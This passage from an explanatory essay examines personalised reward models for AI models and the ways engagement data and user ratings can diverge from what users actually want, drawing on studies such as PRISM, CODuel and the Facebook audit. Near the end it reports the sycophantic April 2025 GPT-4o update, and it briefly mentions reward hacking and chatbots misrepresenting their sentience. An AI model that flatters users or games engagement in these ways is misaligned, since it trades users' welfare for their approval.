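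Their method (VRF) also makes more cautious predictions when a user's preferred reply differs between the directions that matter to them. The short reply scores 2 higher on brevity and 2 lower on warmth, so for the user with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the weighted average difference is 1.6 and the variance is 1.44. VRF divides the average by $\sqrt{1 + \pi\sigma^2/8}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance, before applying the Bradley-Terry formula. This lowers the predicted chance that the user picks the short reply from 83 to 78 per cent.

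### How much users have to differ

A personalised reward model can learn shared directions only from differences between users. If every user weighted brevity exactly twice as heavily as warmth, the model could learn one combined score from their comparisons but could not separate the two qualities. It then could not represent the preferences of a new user who cared only about warmth, however many comparisons the others had made.

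*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) formalises this requirement. Together, the users' weights must span every direction that could change which response is best. Weights that vary in all $K$ directions are sufficient, which takes at least $K$ users. Kang measures success by regret, the utility users lose when the system's top-ranked response isn't their best one. If the requirement is met, a simple learner that keeps acting on its current estimates keeps its total regret below a fixed limit, however long it runs. If not, regret grows at least logarithmically with the number of interactions, for a broad class of learners. This lower bound doubles between a thousand and a million interactions, so a lack of diversity makes learning slower but not impossible.

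The theorems cover a fixed set of users, not newcomers. They also assume that each user's best response beats the runner-up by a minimum margin, which excludes near-ties and may already ensure much of what the diversity condition is for. Kang's only test is a simulation, and its online part has ten users and ten directions. It doesn't show whether the users in any real dataset are diverse enough.

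### The gains that researchers report

Testing these methods on real people requires data that link many judgments to each person. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) provides such data for 1,500 people in 75 countries, who wrote their own prompts, many about values or controversies, and rated replies from 21 language models. Community Alignment, a later dataset from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), covers about 15,000 people in five countries and was designed to capture preferences that models cannot learn from data collected in the usual way.

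Researchers also use PersonalLLM, which has simulated users, and a collection of Reddit posts for which annotators compared summaries. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adds votes from the Chatbot Arena website. Its method uses each user's few comparisons to guess which responses in a large shared pool that user would like, then retrains on the comparisons and the confident guesses.

The table shows how often each method predicted the choices of new users, next to a Bradley-Terry model that gives everybody the same scores.

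| Study | Data | Comparisons per user in training | Personalised | Same scores for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues | PersonalLLM, most diverse users | 45 (9 for new users) | 93.3% | 86.4% |
| Bose and colleagues | Reddit summaries | 100 (50 for new users) | 66.2% | 60.0% |
| Bose and colleagues | PRISM | about 4 | 71.0% | 61.0% |
| Lee and colleagues | Reddit summaries | 150 | 62.4% | 60.4% |
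| Lee and colleagues | PRISM | few (about 6 conversations) | 61.6% | 60.2% |
| Xu and colleagues | Reddit summaries | 100 | 70.1% | 64.3% |
| Xu and colleagues | Chatbot Arena | 25 (12 for new users) | 81.0% | 78.1% |

The PersonalLLM result is the least informative about real people because each simulated user is a weighted mixture of ten reward models, which is exactly the structure LoRe assumes. The result confirms that LoRe can find this structure when it exists.

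Results for real people are more modest, apart from LoRe's ten-point gain on PRISM, which Lee and colleagues did not reproduce. When they ran LoRe on PRISM with a different underlying model, it scored 59.7 per cent for new users, slightly below the Bradley-Terry model. On Chatbot Arena, Xu and colleagues measured 78.4 per cent for LoRe, 78.1 for the Bradley-Terry model and 77.2 for the method of *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which trains a reward model to adapt quickly to new users. Only PerSPL was clearly better, and it had the extra pool of responses. The Arena users in this comparison had also cast far more votes than the site's average visitor.

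VRF's advantage on PRISM is clearer in its predicted probabilities than in its accuracy. On average, the probability it gave a choice differed from how often people made that choice by 2.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for the Bradley-Terry model. A developer could use such probabilities to decide when to rely on an estimate of a user and when to use one for the whole population instead.

Held-out comparisons can show only whether a model predicts choices between existing responses. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a P-RLHF assistant on PRISM and invited participants to talk to it two years after the original study. The 530 who returned each compared four assistants without knowing which was which. After one reply, they preferred the personalised assistant in 31.8 per cent of trials, an assistant trained on everybody's pooled ratings in 28.5 per cent, the unmodified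 starting model in 22.0 per cent, and a version given only a written description of the user in 17.7 per cent.

After full conversations, participants rated the personalised assistant 5.8 points out of 100 above the starting model and the pooled one 4.3 points above it, so most of the improvement came simply from training on PRISM. The difference of about 1.5 points was statistically significant, but Kirk and colleagues did not test an assistant that used another participant's embedding. Without that comparison, it's hard to tell whether people rated the personalised assistant higher because it suited them individually or because this way of training produces a slightly better assistant for everybody.

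The same doubt applies to most of the table. A personalised model has more parameters than a single set of scores and is trained differently, so it might outperform them by describing the population better, without having learned anything about individuals. A fairer test would compare the model with the same model minus its personal part.

### Removing the personal part

Eldagla and colleagues ran this test. Their method, Reward Basis Decomposition, splits each user's weights into a part shared by the whole population and a personal deviation:

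$$w_u = \bar{w} + \delta_u$$

Training fits both parts and penalises large values in each separately. Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero afterwards leaves one reward model for all users, and the change in accuracy on held-out comparisons measures how much the personal part contributed.

On Community Alignment, in a sample of 200 English-language users with a median of 225 comparisons each, the personal part changed accuracy by −0.07 ± 0.19 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. On PRISM, with 1,029 users and much less data per person, the direction fitted to a user predicted that user's choices about as well as the direction fitted to another user chosen at random.

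The shared part did improve predictions. On Community Alignment, the full model was right about 67 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for the existing reward model that supplied the vectors. The population's common preferences accounted for all three points of that gain, though a researcher who compared only these two figures might have credited it to personalisation.

A null result like this could mean that the method can't find personal preferences, so Eldagla and colleagues created 60 artificial users who liked and disliked different qualities and tested the method on them. All the users judged the same responses, and on 37 per cent of the distinct pairs, at least two users preferred different responses. A single shared direction predicted 52 per cent of choices, while each user's own direction predicted 91 per cent. Over four runs, users' own directions were on average 40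 percentage points more accurate than other users' directions.

The researchers then added an artificial preference to the real PRISM vectors by dividing users into two groups with opposite preferences along one direction. They gave each user 15 comparisons. Without the artificial preference, the method correctly predicted about 54 per cent of choices. When the preference was half as large as the typical difference between two responses, the method correctly predicted 83 per cent of choices and assigned 99 per cent of users to the right group.

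Two further checks tested whether the penalty on personal deviations had suppressed real differences and whether there was too little data per user. Varying the penalty or removing it completely made no difference. Personalisation showed no benefit for users with at least 200 comparisons, or for the 37 users with at least 250.

The few-shot test is closest to the nurse's situation. Eldagla and colleagues learned the directions and the population's weights from 140 users, froze them, and fitted a personal deviation for each of 60 new users. The population's weights alone predicted 66.6 per cent of the new users' choices. Adding a deviation fitted to 5 comparisons reduced this to 65.4 per cent, and one fitted to 50 comparisons gave 66.1 per cent. These differences are small and mostly close to the noise, but for every number of comparisons tested, predictions for new users were on average at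 least as accurate without the personal deviation.

The study also reports a bug that helps explain LoRe's high accuracy on PRISM. LoRe's published code stored each preferred response as plain text but each rejected response as a list, which put brackets and quotation marks around the rejected text. A model could therefore identify the preferred response from the punctuation alone. Accuracy on held-out comparisons was about 98 per cent with the bug and about 59 per cent after the correction, no better than the existing reward model. The 98 per cent doesn't match the 71 per cent reported in LoRe's paper, but LoRe's developers told Eldagla and colleagues that the bug had affected their published results.

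The bug probably doesn't explain the gains that Xu and colleagues found. In their tests the Bradley-Terry model used the same vectors as LoRe and PerSPL, so stray punctuation would have helped it too.

### Why the personal part might add nothing

The null result could mean that people's preferences barely differ in these datasets, that there are too few comparisons per person, or that the model represents preferences in a way that misses the differences.

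Too little data is a plausible explanation for PRISM but a weaker one for Community Alignment, where 225 comparisons are used to estimate only a handful of weights. The planted signal was easy to find with 15 comparisons, but it was strong, and a subtler preference might need far more data. Estimating a subtle preference from a few noisy choices could reduce accuracy by more than the preference itself adds, which would fit the slight losses in the few-shot test.

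The test could also miss real differences between users, because accuracy depends only on which response the model ranks higher. Suppose the average user values the short reply 1 unit more than the warm one, and the nurse values it only 0.7 units more. Her chance of picking it is 67 per cent, compared with the average user's 73. A model that learned this difference would still predict the short reply every time, so its accuracy would not change. The null result therefore shows that the fitted personal deviations rarely changed a ranking for the better, but leaves open whether people differ in how strongly they prefer the same response.

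The representation is the hardest explanation to rule out. All the vectors came from one existing reward model, Skywork, which was trained on general preferences and may have discarded qualities that matter to some people and not to others. The planted preferences can't test for this, because Eldagla and colleagues defined each one as a direction in those same vectors. Their controls show that the method finds individual differences when the vectors contain them, but not that the vectors contain the differences between real people.

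Another weakness is that the weights stay fixed across topics. The nurse might want warmth when she asks about quitting and brevity when she asks about tax. If her comparisons cover both, her average weights could look like everybody else's even though her preferences are distinctive and consistent. A model whose weights vary by topic could represent these preferences, but it would need more comparisons per person.

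The results from Reddit seem to fit this explanation. The annotators did one narrow task, so a personal standard such as "keep the details" would apply to nearly every comparison. On this task, Xu and colleagues found that two personalised methods beat the Bradley-Terry model by more than five points on new annotators. In open-ended chats on Chatbot Arena, most personalised methods gained little or nothing. The Reddit figures don't isolate the effect of personalisation, so better modelling of the annotators as a group might explain some of the gain.

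People's preferences can differ more than these models detect. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can tell which response suits a particular user. The best one tested, Gemini-3-Flash, scored below 76 per cent in every domain, while a reference oracle was almost always right. The benchmark evidently contains the information that separates users, but larger reward models were not reliably better at using it.

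Taken together, the evidence counts most strongly against large individual differences in general style that hold across topics and show up in the vectors. Those are the differences that the controls would have caught. Eldagla and colleagues are similarly careful, and limit their conclusion to what their method can recover from two datasets with one linear model and one source of vectors. Even on artificial users who resembled one another to varying degrees, it matched only about half of them to their own planted direction. (LoRe matched fewer.)

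### Learning about a user during a session

A developer working from a fixed dataset can't choose which comparisons a user makes, but an assistant in use could. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) tests how much this helps. In the experiment, a chatbot tutors a series of students, who each ask 24 questions. It can answer in six styles, such as a rigorous proof, a worked example or a concise cheat-sheet. For every question, it shows two answers and the student picks one.

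The students are simulated. A language model, gpt-6-luna, reads a description of a student, compares the two answers and supplies the click.

The CODuel method begins with no preference data. It gives each student seven weights, one for each of six styles and one for a separate model's rating of how well a style suits the question. After each session, it updates its estimate of how weights vary across students and uses this to set the next student's starting weights. It then revises that student's weights after every click. When choosing which two answers to show, CODuel also takes into account what it would learn from the click, so it may show a slightly worse pair now to choose better ones later.

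Estimates learned from other users can be wrong for a new user who is unlike them. CODuel therefore keeps a second estimate based only on the current student's clicks. It uses data from other students only as long as doing so has predicted earlier students' choices better than using each student's own clicks alone.

Puech and colleagues score a method from 0, for showing random pairs, to 100, for always showing the student's two favourite answers. On three groups of 350 new simulated students, CODuel scored 48, 44 and 46. A version that learned about each student separately scored 30, 27 and 28. The advantage of using other students' data grew over time. CODuel's avoidable losses per student were 14 to 16 per cent lower than the separate version's in the first quarter of arrivals and 27 to 31 per cent lower in the last quarter.

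A reference method given each student's best weights in advance scored 85, 81 and 82. After 24 clicks, CODuel still scored far lower, even with well-behaved simulated students.

These results look much better than the null result on real users, but the simulation builds in some of the structure that CODuel relies on. In two of the three groups, the descriptions combine a few shared traits, such as preferred length and tone, and each student's description stays the same for the whole session. When Puech and colleagues scrambled which styles each student liked, so that one student's tastes gave no information about another's, CODuel did about as well as the version that learned from each student alone.

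Two of the researchers also judged 204 of the comparisons. The simulated student's choices matched theirs 74 and 73 per cent of the time, and the two researchers' choices matched each other 70 per cent of the time. This shows that the model interprets the descriptions about as well as a person does. It doesn't show that real students behave as described, and there is some reason to doubt that they do. When Kirk and colleagues had an older model, GPT-4o, play each PRISM-X participant, it reproduced the overall ranking of the four assistants but was far less reliable about individual people's judgments.

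Even a method that scored 100 would have learned only which answers students choose. Puech and colleagues note that the style a student prefers may not be the one that helps them learn, and they did not measure learning. *One Adapts to Any* notes that a reward model trained only on someone's past feedback may exaggerate their more extreme preferences, which would make this problem worse.

Two students might both pick the cheat-sheet every time, one because she already understands the material and needs a quick reminder before an exam, the other because he has never understood it and finds the longer explanations discouraging. Their clicks are identical, so a perfect personalised reward model would give them the same weights and show both more cheat-sheets.

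## Why usage data does not reveal what users want

A developer who watched the two students for a year could predict their clicks very well without learning that one of them was avoiding the explanations he needed. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this difficulty with an imaginary smart pantry that observes what its owner eats and orders more of it. The pantry reliably restocks milk. But the owner can't resist Doritos, and used to limit how many they ate by keeping only a few small bags at home. The small bags empty quickly, so the pantry orders large ones, and then more of those. The owner ends up eating far more Doritos than they want to, even though the pantry correctly predicted what they would eat.

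The manufacturer has no motive to cause this, because it sells pantries and wants contented customers. It has run into the inversion problem, because it can observe what the owner eats but not what the owner wants. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to sonar, where calculating distances from echo times requires knowing how sound travels through water. Similarly, inferring preferences from eating records requires some knowledge of psychology. More records would help the pantry predict what its owner will eat, but not determine whether the owner wants to eat it.

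Fatigue, like a lack of self-control, can make people's choices a poor guide to what they want. Radiologists may make up to 25 per cent more errors at the end of a shift than at the start, and a system trained on their diagnoses would also learn from those they made while tired. Paid annotators who compare responses for hours presumably get tired too.

### An impulsive side and a reflective side

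Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give a mathematical model of someone watching a feed. The person has an impulsive side, which reacts only to the current item, and a reflective side, which thinks ahead. If an item appeals to the impulsive side, the person goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise, the reflective side decides whether to stop. The model uses four quantities:

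- $v$ is the average value of an item to the reflective side while that side is still interested.
- $W$ is the value of what the person could otherwise do in the time that one item takes.
- $q$ is the chance, after each item, that the reflective side is still interested.
- $p$ is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive side, which the paper calls "moreishness".

While the reflective side is interested, the person gains $v - W$ per item, and this lasts for $1/(1-q)$ items on average. After that, the items are worth nothing and each one costs $W$, but the person can't stop until an item fails to appeal to the impulsive side. This adds $p/(1-p)$ items on average. So, for someone who uses the platform:

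$$\text{expected welfare} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

$$\text{expected session length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose the nurse watches cooking videos after work and the programmer watches videos of people arguing. For both of them, $W = 1$ and $v = 2$.

| | q | p | Videos per session | Welfare per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 8/9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Programmer | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |

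Suppose a nurse and a programmer each watch nine videos in sessions of equal length. The nurse wanted to watch all nine, but the programmer wanted to watch only five, and watching the other four undid most of the benefit he had gained. If the platform measures satisfaction by session length, it will rate them as equally satisfied.

The platform could learn a little more from the full distribution of session lengths than from the average. Single-video sessions make up 11 per cent of the nurse's sessions and 4 per cent of the programmer's, so the platform could tell these two apart. But swapping $p$ and $q$ does not change the distribution. With $v = 4$, a user with $q = 0.8$ and $p = 0.5$ has a welfare of 14 and one with $q = 0.5$ and $p = 0.8$ has a welfare of 2, yet their session lengths follow the same distribution.

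In the model, only the reflective side's preferences count as the person's real ones, and some people would reject that description of themselves. A hedonist might also object that the programmer probably enjoyed some of the last four videos, which have zero value in the model.

### Why engagement can rise until users quit

Suppose the platform tests more and more gripping videos on the programmer, with $q$ still at 0.8 and $v$ at 2. As $p$ rises from 0 to 5/6, his sessions grow from 5 videos to 10, so every test looks like an improvement, but his welfare falls from 5 to 0. If $p$ rises further, he expects a visit to leave him worse off. His reflective side can't reliably end a session, but it can keep him from starting one, so he stops visiting and his engagement drops from 10 videos to none. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if only $p$ varies, the value that maximises session length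 always leaves the user with zero welfare.

People with better things to do quit sooner. If $W$ were 1.5, the programmer would leave when $p$ passed 0.625. The platform can therefore learn something by tracking both how many people use it and how long they stay. Longer sessions among fewer people suggest that the content has become more moreish but not more valuable.

The quality that makes content gripping may also make it more worthwhile, so gripping content isn't always bad for users. If $v = 2 + p$, the programmer's welfare rises from 5 to a peak of about 6.5, when sessions last about 6.2 videos. It then falls as sessions get longer, reaching zero at about 14.5 videos.

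Engagement can mislead even when the user has no impulsive side. Suppose $p = 0$ and the items are an assistant's replies to a tax question. An assistant that settles the question in two replies on average, each worth 4, gives the user a welfare of 6. One that spreads the answer over five replies, each worth 2, produces a longer conversation but a welfare of only 5.

Kleinberg and colleagues also show that maximising engagement gives users close to the highest welfare available if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. But a platform can't tell from session lengths whether its content meets those conditions.

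### Telling preferences from mistakes

The two-sided model works because it specifies how people go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could infer without such a specification. They describe a person by a reward function, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality, biases and bad habits. The observer knows only the person's behaviour, but Armstrong and Mindermann generously assume that this includes what the person would do in every possible situation.

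Any reward function fits a user's behaviour, given a suitable planner. Suppose a programmer opens a feed every night at one o'clock. He may want to do that and be perfectly rational. He may want the opposite and have a planner that always picks the worst option. Or he may want nothing in particular and act on reflex. Each explanation predicts everything he does, so watching him for longer can't rule any of them out.

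Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't resolve this ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. All three explanations are about as short as a description of the behaviour. A believable account, in which he enjoys a few videos, would rather sleep and has poor self-control late at night, is probably longer because it must specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the believable account is longer but do not prove it. They do show that, for any reasonable programming language, reversing both the reward function and the planner gives an explanation of about the same length with exactly opposite preferences.

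In their poker example, Alice has a strong hand, and Bob can beat it only if he holds two particular cards. She calls his bet. She may want to win the money and have calculated that Bob probably doesn't have those cards. Or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and have judged from his confidence that he does have them. She takes the same action in both cases, even though her aims are opposite.

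Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people can work out what their friends want because they share "normative assumptions" about what is worth wanting and what counts as a mistake. These assumptions cannot be learned from observation alone.

Several such assumptions would avoid the result. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people choose better options more often and their errors are random, so a mistake that someone makes every night counts as a preference. Other researchers specify a bias, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and estimate its strength together with the person's preferences. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that a person's reflective side is right. A developer could also assume that people accurately say what they want when asked, at least on average.

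Some ambiguity can remain even after the observer has chosen an assumption about how people make choices. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) studies people who discount the future in ways that can make them change their minds as a reward gets closer, and notes that several reward functions may produce the same behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that many methods that model people's errors also assume that the way people choose stays fixed. That assumption is doubtful for someone who is still learning what an assistant is good for.

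### The Facebook audit

Studying the gap on a real platform requires a measure of what users want other than their behaviour. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) used people's own ratings. They interviewed 662 Facebook users in the US over Zoom, who shared their screens. Interviewers recorded the order of the first 60 posts in each user's News Feed and the apparent race of the people who had posted them. Users rated each post from a person on a scale from 1 ("can skip") to 7 (definitely want to see).

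Among posts that users said they wanted to see equally, News Feed ranked those from the user's own racial group an average of 1.19 places higher (standard error 0.21). The users' ratings showed no significant preference for their own group. Agan and colleagues repeated the audit with 200 users in India, comparing Hindus and Muslims, and found a difference of 1.11 places.

They suggest that people scroll through posts quickly, and that quick choices show biases people don't endorse when they stop to think. To check this, they also examined People You May Know, which recommends new friends. Survey respondents said they chose friends more deliberately than they reacted to posts. Among the 436 US participants in this check, the friend recommendations showed no detectable bias, and the data ruled out an effect larger than about 0.19 places.

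For 104 users, the researchers also recorded the last ten posts each had reacted to or commented on. Members of the user's own group had written 60 per cent of these posts, compared with 51 per cent of the first ten posts in News Feed and 45 per cent of the ten posts users rated highest.

This is good evidence that the rankings differ systematically from what people say they want, but weaker evidence that quick behaviour is the cause. Facebook's two algorithms differ in many other ways, and their workings are not public. The ratings were also not fully comparable, because users rated posts by how much they wanted to see them but suggested friends by how familiar they were. Participants may also have hidden their prejudices from the interviewers, although the researchers did not tell them that the study concerned race, and none of the 50 participants they asked had guessed.

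Agan and colleagues isolated the effect of speed in a laboratory experiment. They asked 981 people to choose films recommended by strangers, and randomly assigned the strangers names that suggested their race and gender. Participants were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film recommended by someone from their own group when they were under time pressure, and 1.4 points more likely when they had plenty of time. A ranking algorithm trained on the rushed choices moved own-group recommendations up by 2.7 places, while one trained on the unhurried choices moved them up by about one place.

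A second experiment, with 753 white men, found no significant own-group preference in their choices, whether rushed or unhurried. Even so, algorithms trained on these choices favoured own-group recommendations, by 3.3 places for the rushed data and 1.9 for the unhurried data. These algorithms average over many choices by similar people about similar content, which removes much of the noise and lets a slight bias decide the ranking. Averaging can also apply the bias to users who don't share it. Pooling usage data may therefore make an unwanted habit more influential than it was in any one person's behaviour.

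### Usage data from assistants

The audit and the two-sided model both concern feeds, where new items arrive without the user asking. People usually have to type something to get a reply from an assistant, which gives their reflective side more chances to influence what they do. But some developers optimise chatbots for engagement, as Nie and colleagues did for Meta's characters through 15 rounds of development in 15 months. They say the field still lacks principled methods for detecting reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores in ways its developers did not intend.

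In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) show how well researchers can predict engagement with an assistant. They trained a classifier to estimate, from a conversation and the assistant's response, whether the user would return for a new session within six hours. They applied it to candidate assistants' responses in 4,832 test cases and converted the scores into forecasts of how each candidate would change engagement over seven days. They then checked the forecasts against 113 comparisons from eight later experiments with real users. The forecasts scored 81 per cent on a measure that penalises both false alarms and missed changes, and they never got the direction of a significant change wrong. Without the conversion step, the classifier scored 34 per cent and got the direction wrong 31 times.

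The smart pantry could also have passed this kind of test, because both the forecast and the outcome are about what users do. The programmer might return within six hours because the first answer helped, or because it made him more anxious. Li and colleagues note that later calibration cannot fix a training label that represents the wrong thing.

Long conversations with a chatbot can be bad ones. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines users who in some cases exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. The rest of a conversation was on average more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest, and over 50 per cent longer after the chatbot misrepresented its sentience. These are correlations, so the messages may not have caused the extra length. But a system that rewarded long conversations would still reward the replies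 that tend to come before them.

### Comparing quick and deliberate behaviour

Search engines have had modest success inferring what people want from what they do. People tend to click on results near the top of the page even when better ones appear lower down. Researchers measured this habit with eye-tracking studies, and search engines could then correct for it without a full theory of how searchers think.

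Kleinberg and colleagues propose a similar correction for impulsive behaviour. Clicking takes less thought than reading an article to the end or writing a comment. If a type of content gets many clicks but few comments, the clicks are probably a poor guide to how much people want it. Agan and colleagues suggest training a model to predict this difference for each type of content, then using the prediction to adjust the ranking.

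Even the most deliberate behaviour on record may be partly impulsive, so the developer has to extrapolate to behaviour with no impulse in it. Suppose gossip videos lead science videos by 30 percentage points in how often people let them play, and by 10 points in how often people comment. Surveys rate the automaticity of letting a video play at 3 and of commenting at 1. A straight line through these two points puts the lead at zero when automaticity is zero, which suggests that people want both kinds of video equally. The same data also fit a curve that flattens out near zero, in which case people might prefer gossip by 8 points.

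This method also assumes that both behaviours express the same preference, and that behaviour which is deliberate for most people is deliberate for this user. But the programmer might write furious comments at one in the morning without deliberating. Agan and colleagues' automaticity surveys covered social media, streaming and shopping. A developer would need new ones for assistants, where some people might ask for another response by reflex and others after thinking about it.

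### Calibrating on small surveys

Surveys cost more than usage records, so another proposal is to use a small number of surveys to interpret a large number of records. The developer asks some users what they want, compares their answers with their behaviour, and learns for which kinds of user and content the two differ most. The developer can then correct the usage data for everyone else. In the pantry example, Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a survey in which 50-year-olds regret eating more than a small helping of Doritos a week, while teenage athletes mind much less.

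In the two-sided model, even simple questions are informative. If the programmer says he wanted to watch five videos and the records show nine, then $p/(1-p) = 4$ and $p = 0.8$. The platform could also ask people how worthwhile each session was. Every extra video adds one unit to the nurse's welfare, while the programmer's expected welfare is 1 however long the session lasts, because longer sessions contain more unwanted videos as well as more wanted ones. The platform could therefore use the answers to distinguish the two, even though their average session lengths are identical.

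The platform shouldn't simply minimise unwanted time, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out, because it could do so by driving everyone away.

Calibration treats people with the same recorded characteristics as if the same correction suited them all. If the nurse and the programmer are the same age and use the assistant at the same hours, they may get the same correction, even though only one of them regrets the time. The population-to-individual gap then reappears inside each group. The method also assumes that the relationship between behaviour and preferences stays stable, and that the survey answers are right. (Explicit ratings can themselves diverge from welfare.)

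### Modelling temptation

The third approach estimates a person's weaknesses directly. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, give every item two values for each user. Enrichment is what the user genuinely wants from the item, and temptation is its immediate appeal. The user picks the available option with the highest score:

$$\lambda \times \text{enrichment} + (1-\lambda) \times \text{temptation}$$

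Each user has a personal weight $\lambda$, and the options include whatever the user could do off the platform. Suppose the programmer's $\lambda$ is 0.3:

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.8 |
| Drama | 6 | 5 | 5.3 |
| Argument videos | 4 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Checking work messages | 3 | 6 | 5.1 |

If the platform recommends only the documentary, he checks his work messages instead and gets an enrichment of 3. If it recommends only the drama, he watches it and gets 6. If it adds the argument videos, he chooses those and gets 4. The best recommendation is therefore the drama alone, which is neither the most enriching item nor the most tempting one. One of the researchers once rented *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight. For a student who should be revising for an exam, the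 best recommendation may be nothing at all.

Anwar and colleagues estimate the two values by combining choices with ratings. They assume that every user gives more weight to enrichment when rating an item than when choosing one. This seems plausible for someone who rates a film the next day, but less so for the programmer, who might press thumbs-up on impulse. If his ratings gave more weight to temptation than his choices did, the method would correct in the wrong direction for him.

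In simulations and on the MovieLens collection of film ratings, the method outperformed systems that assumed users' choices showed what they wanted and systems that recommended only the most enriching items. Anwar and colleagues consider it better suited to services like YouTube and Netflix, where people choose what to watch, than to scrolling feeds. Applying it to an assistant would be even harder, since users usually see one answer rather than several to choose from.

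### Systems that change the preferences they measure

A system may also change users' preferences through what it shows them. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) explain why a system trained for long-term engagement has an incentive to do this. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because there is more content for them, so a system can raise engagement by moving people towards those preferences. The usage data would then make it look as if the system were getting better at giving people what they want.

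Carroll and colleagues simulated users whose preferences changed in response to recommendations. A recommender trained for long-term engagement pushed these users towards the same preferences. One that optimised only for the user's next choice did this too, but less. The researchers then trained a model on past interactions to predict how a new recommender would change users' preferences, and used it to penalise changes that differed from "natural" ones, which they defined as those that would occur if users saw random recommendations. The penalised recommender caused fewer unwanted changes in the simulation and still produced engagement.

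The method needs an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour cannot supply this kind of assumption. There is also no good reason to treat the effects of random recommendations as the ideal. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) object that people welcome some of the changes a system causes. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. A recommender that gave that person a taste for mushrooms would be making a wanted change, while one that made the programmer fonder of online arguments might not be.

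Ashton and Franklin conclude that a system must learn users' meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. A usage log doesn't contain these, because someone who watches a film as a guilty pleasure leaves the same record as someone who enjoys it without guilt. They suggest asking for consent before a recommendation changes someone's tastes, or showing users what the system has inferred so that they can reject it. They admit that a system might defeat these safeguards by changing the meta-preferences too.

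In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it more or less relationship-seeking. The more relationship-seeking versions joked, described feelings and showed personal interest in the user. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to different versions, and participants talked to their assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

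In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Participants' attachment grew over the month, as measured by their sadness when conversations ended. It grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions, although most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Talking to the relationship-seeking versions also increased participants' intentions to seek AI companionship in future. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychological or social health, and participants did not rate the relationship-seeking versions as more helpful.

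Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation between liking and wanting, where people enjoy something less but seek it more. They could detect it because they asked about enjoyment and attachment separately. They did not test whether usage data would mislead a developer, since participants followed a fixed schedule and could not show attachment by logging in more often. With an ordinary assistant, growing attachment might well bring people back more often, and a developer who counted only visits would not know that they were enjoying the conversations less.

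## Why users' approval can diverge from their welfare

A developer can avoid some of the guesswork in usage data by asking people whether an answer was good. But people usually rate an answer within seconds of reading it, when they know how it makes them feel and can only guess at its consequences. Suppose the programmer gives an answer a thumbs-up on Sunday, resigns on Monday, and can't pay his rent in March. He is unlikely to change his rating, so it stays in the training data, and the developer never learns that he couldn't pay his rent.

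In *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) accept immediate preference as a reasonable training objective for coding, summarising and finding information, where users can quickly see whether an answer worked. They argue that it is incomplete for relationships, hard decisions and long-term goals, where the answer users welcome is often not the one that helps them.

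Ratings can still be informative about such questions. Suppose the programmer would rate five possible answers as follows, and suppose we somehow knew how much good each would do him in the end:

| Answer | His rating | Eventual benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Tells him he is overreacting | 2 | −3 |
| Recites the law on notice periods | 4 | 0 |
| Sympathises and asks about his savings | 7 | 6 |
| Sympathises and asks nothing | 8 | 3 |
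| Says he is right and should quit tomorrow | 9 | −5 |

If the developer removed the two answers that the user rated below 5, the average benefit would rise from 0.2 to 1.3. But an assistant that always gave his top-rated answer would give him the most harmful one. In this example, a low rating is good evidence that an answer is bad, but a high rating could mean that the answer either helped or flattered him.

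### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT then used. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts, stoked their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. OpenAI describes this signal as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. It initially judged that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thought the ratings had probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It also noted that the assistant's memory of a user can sometimes increase sycophancy. OpenAI did not report a test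 that removed only the thumbs signal, so its account doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

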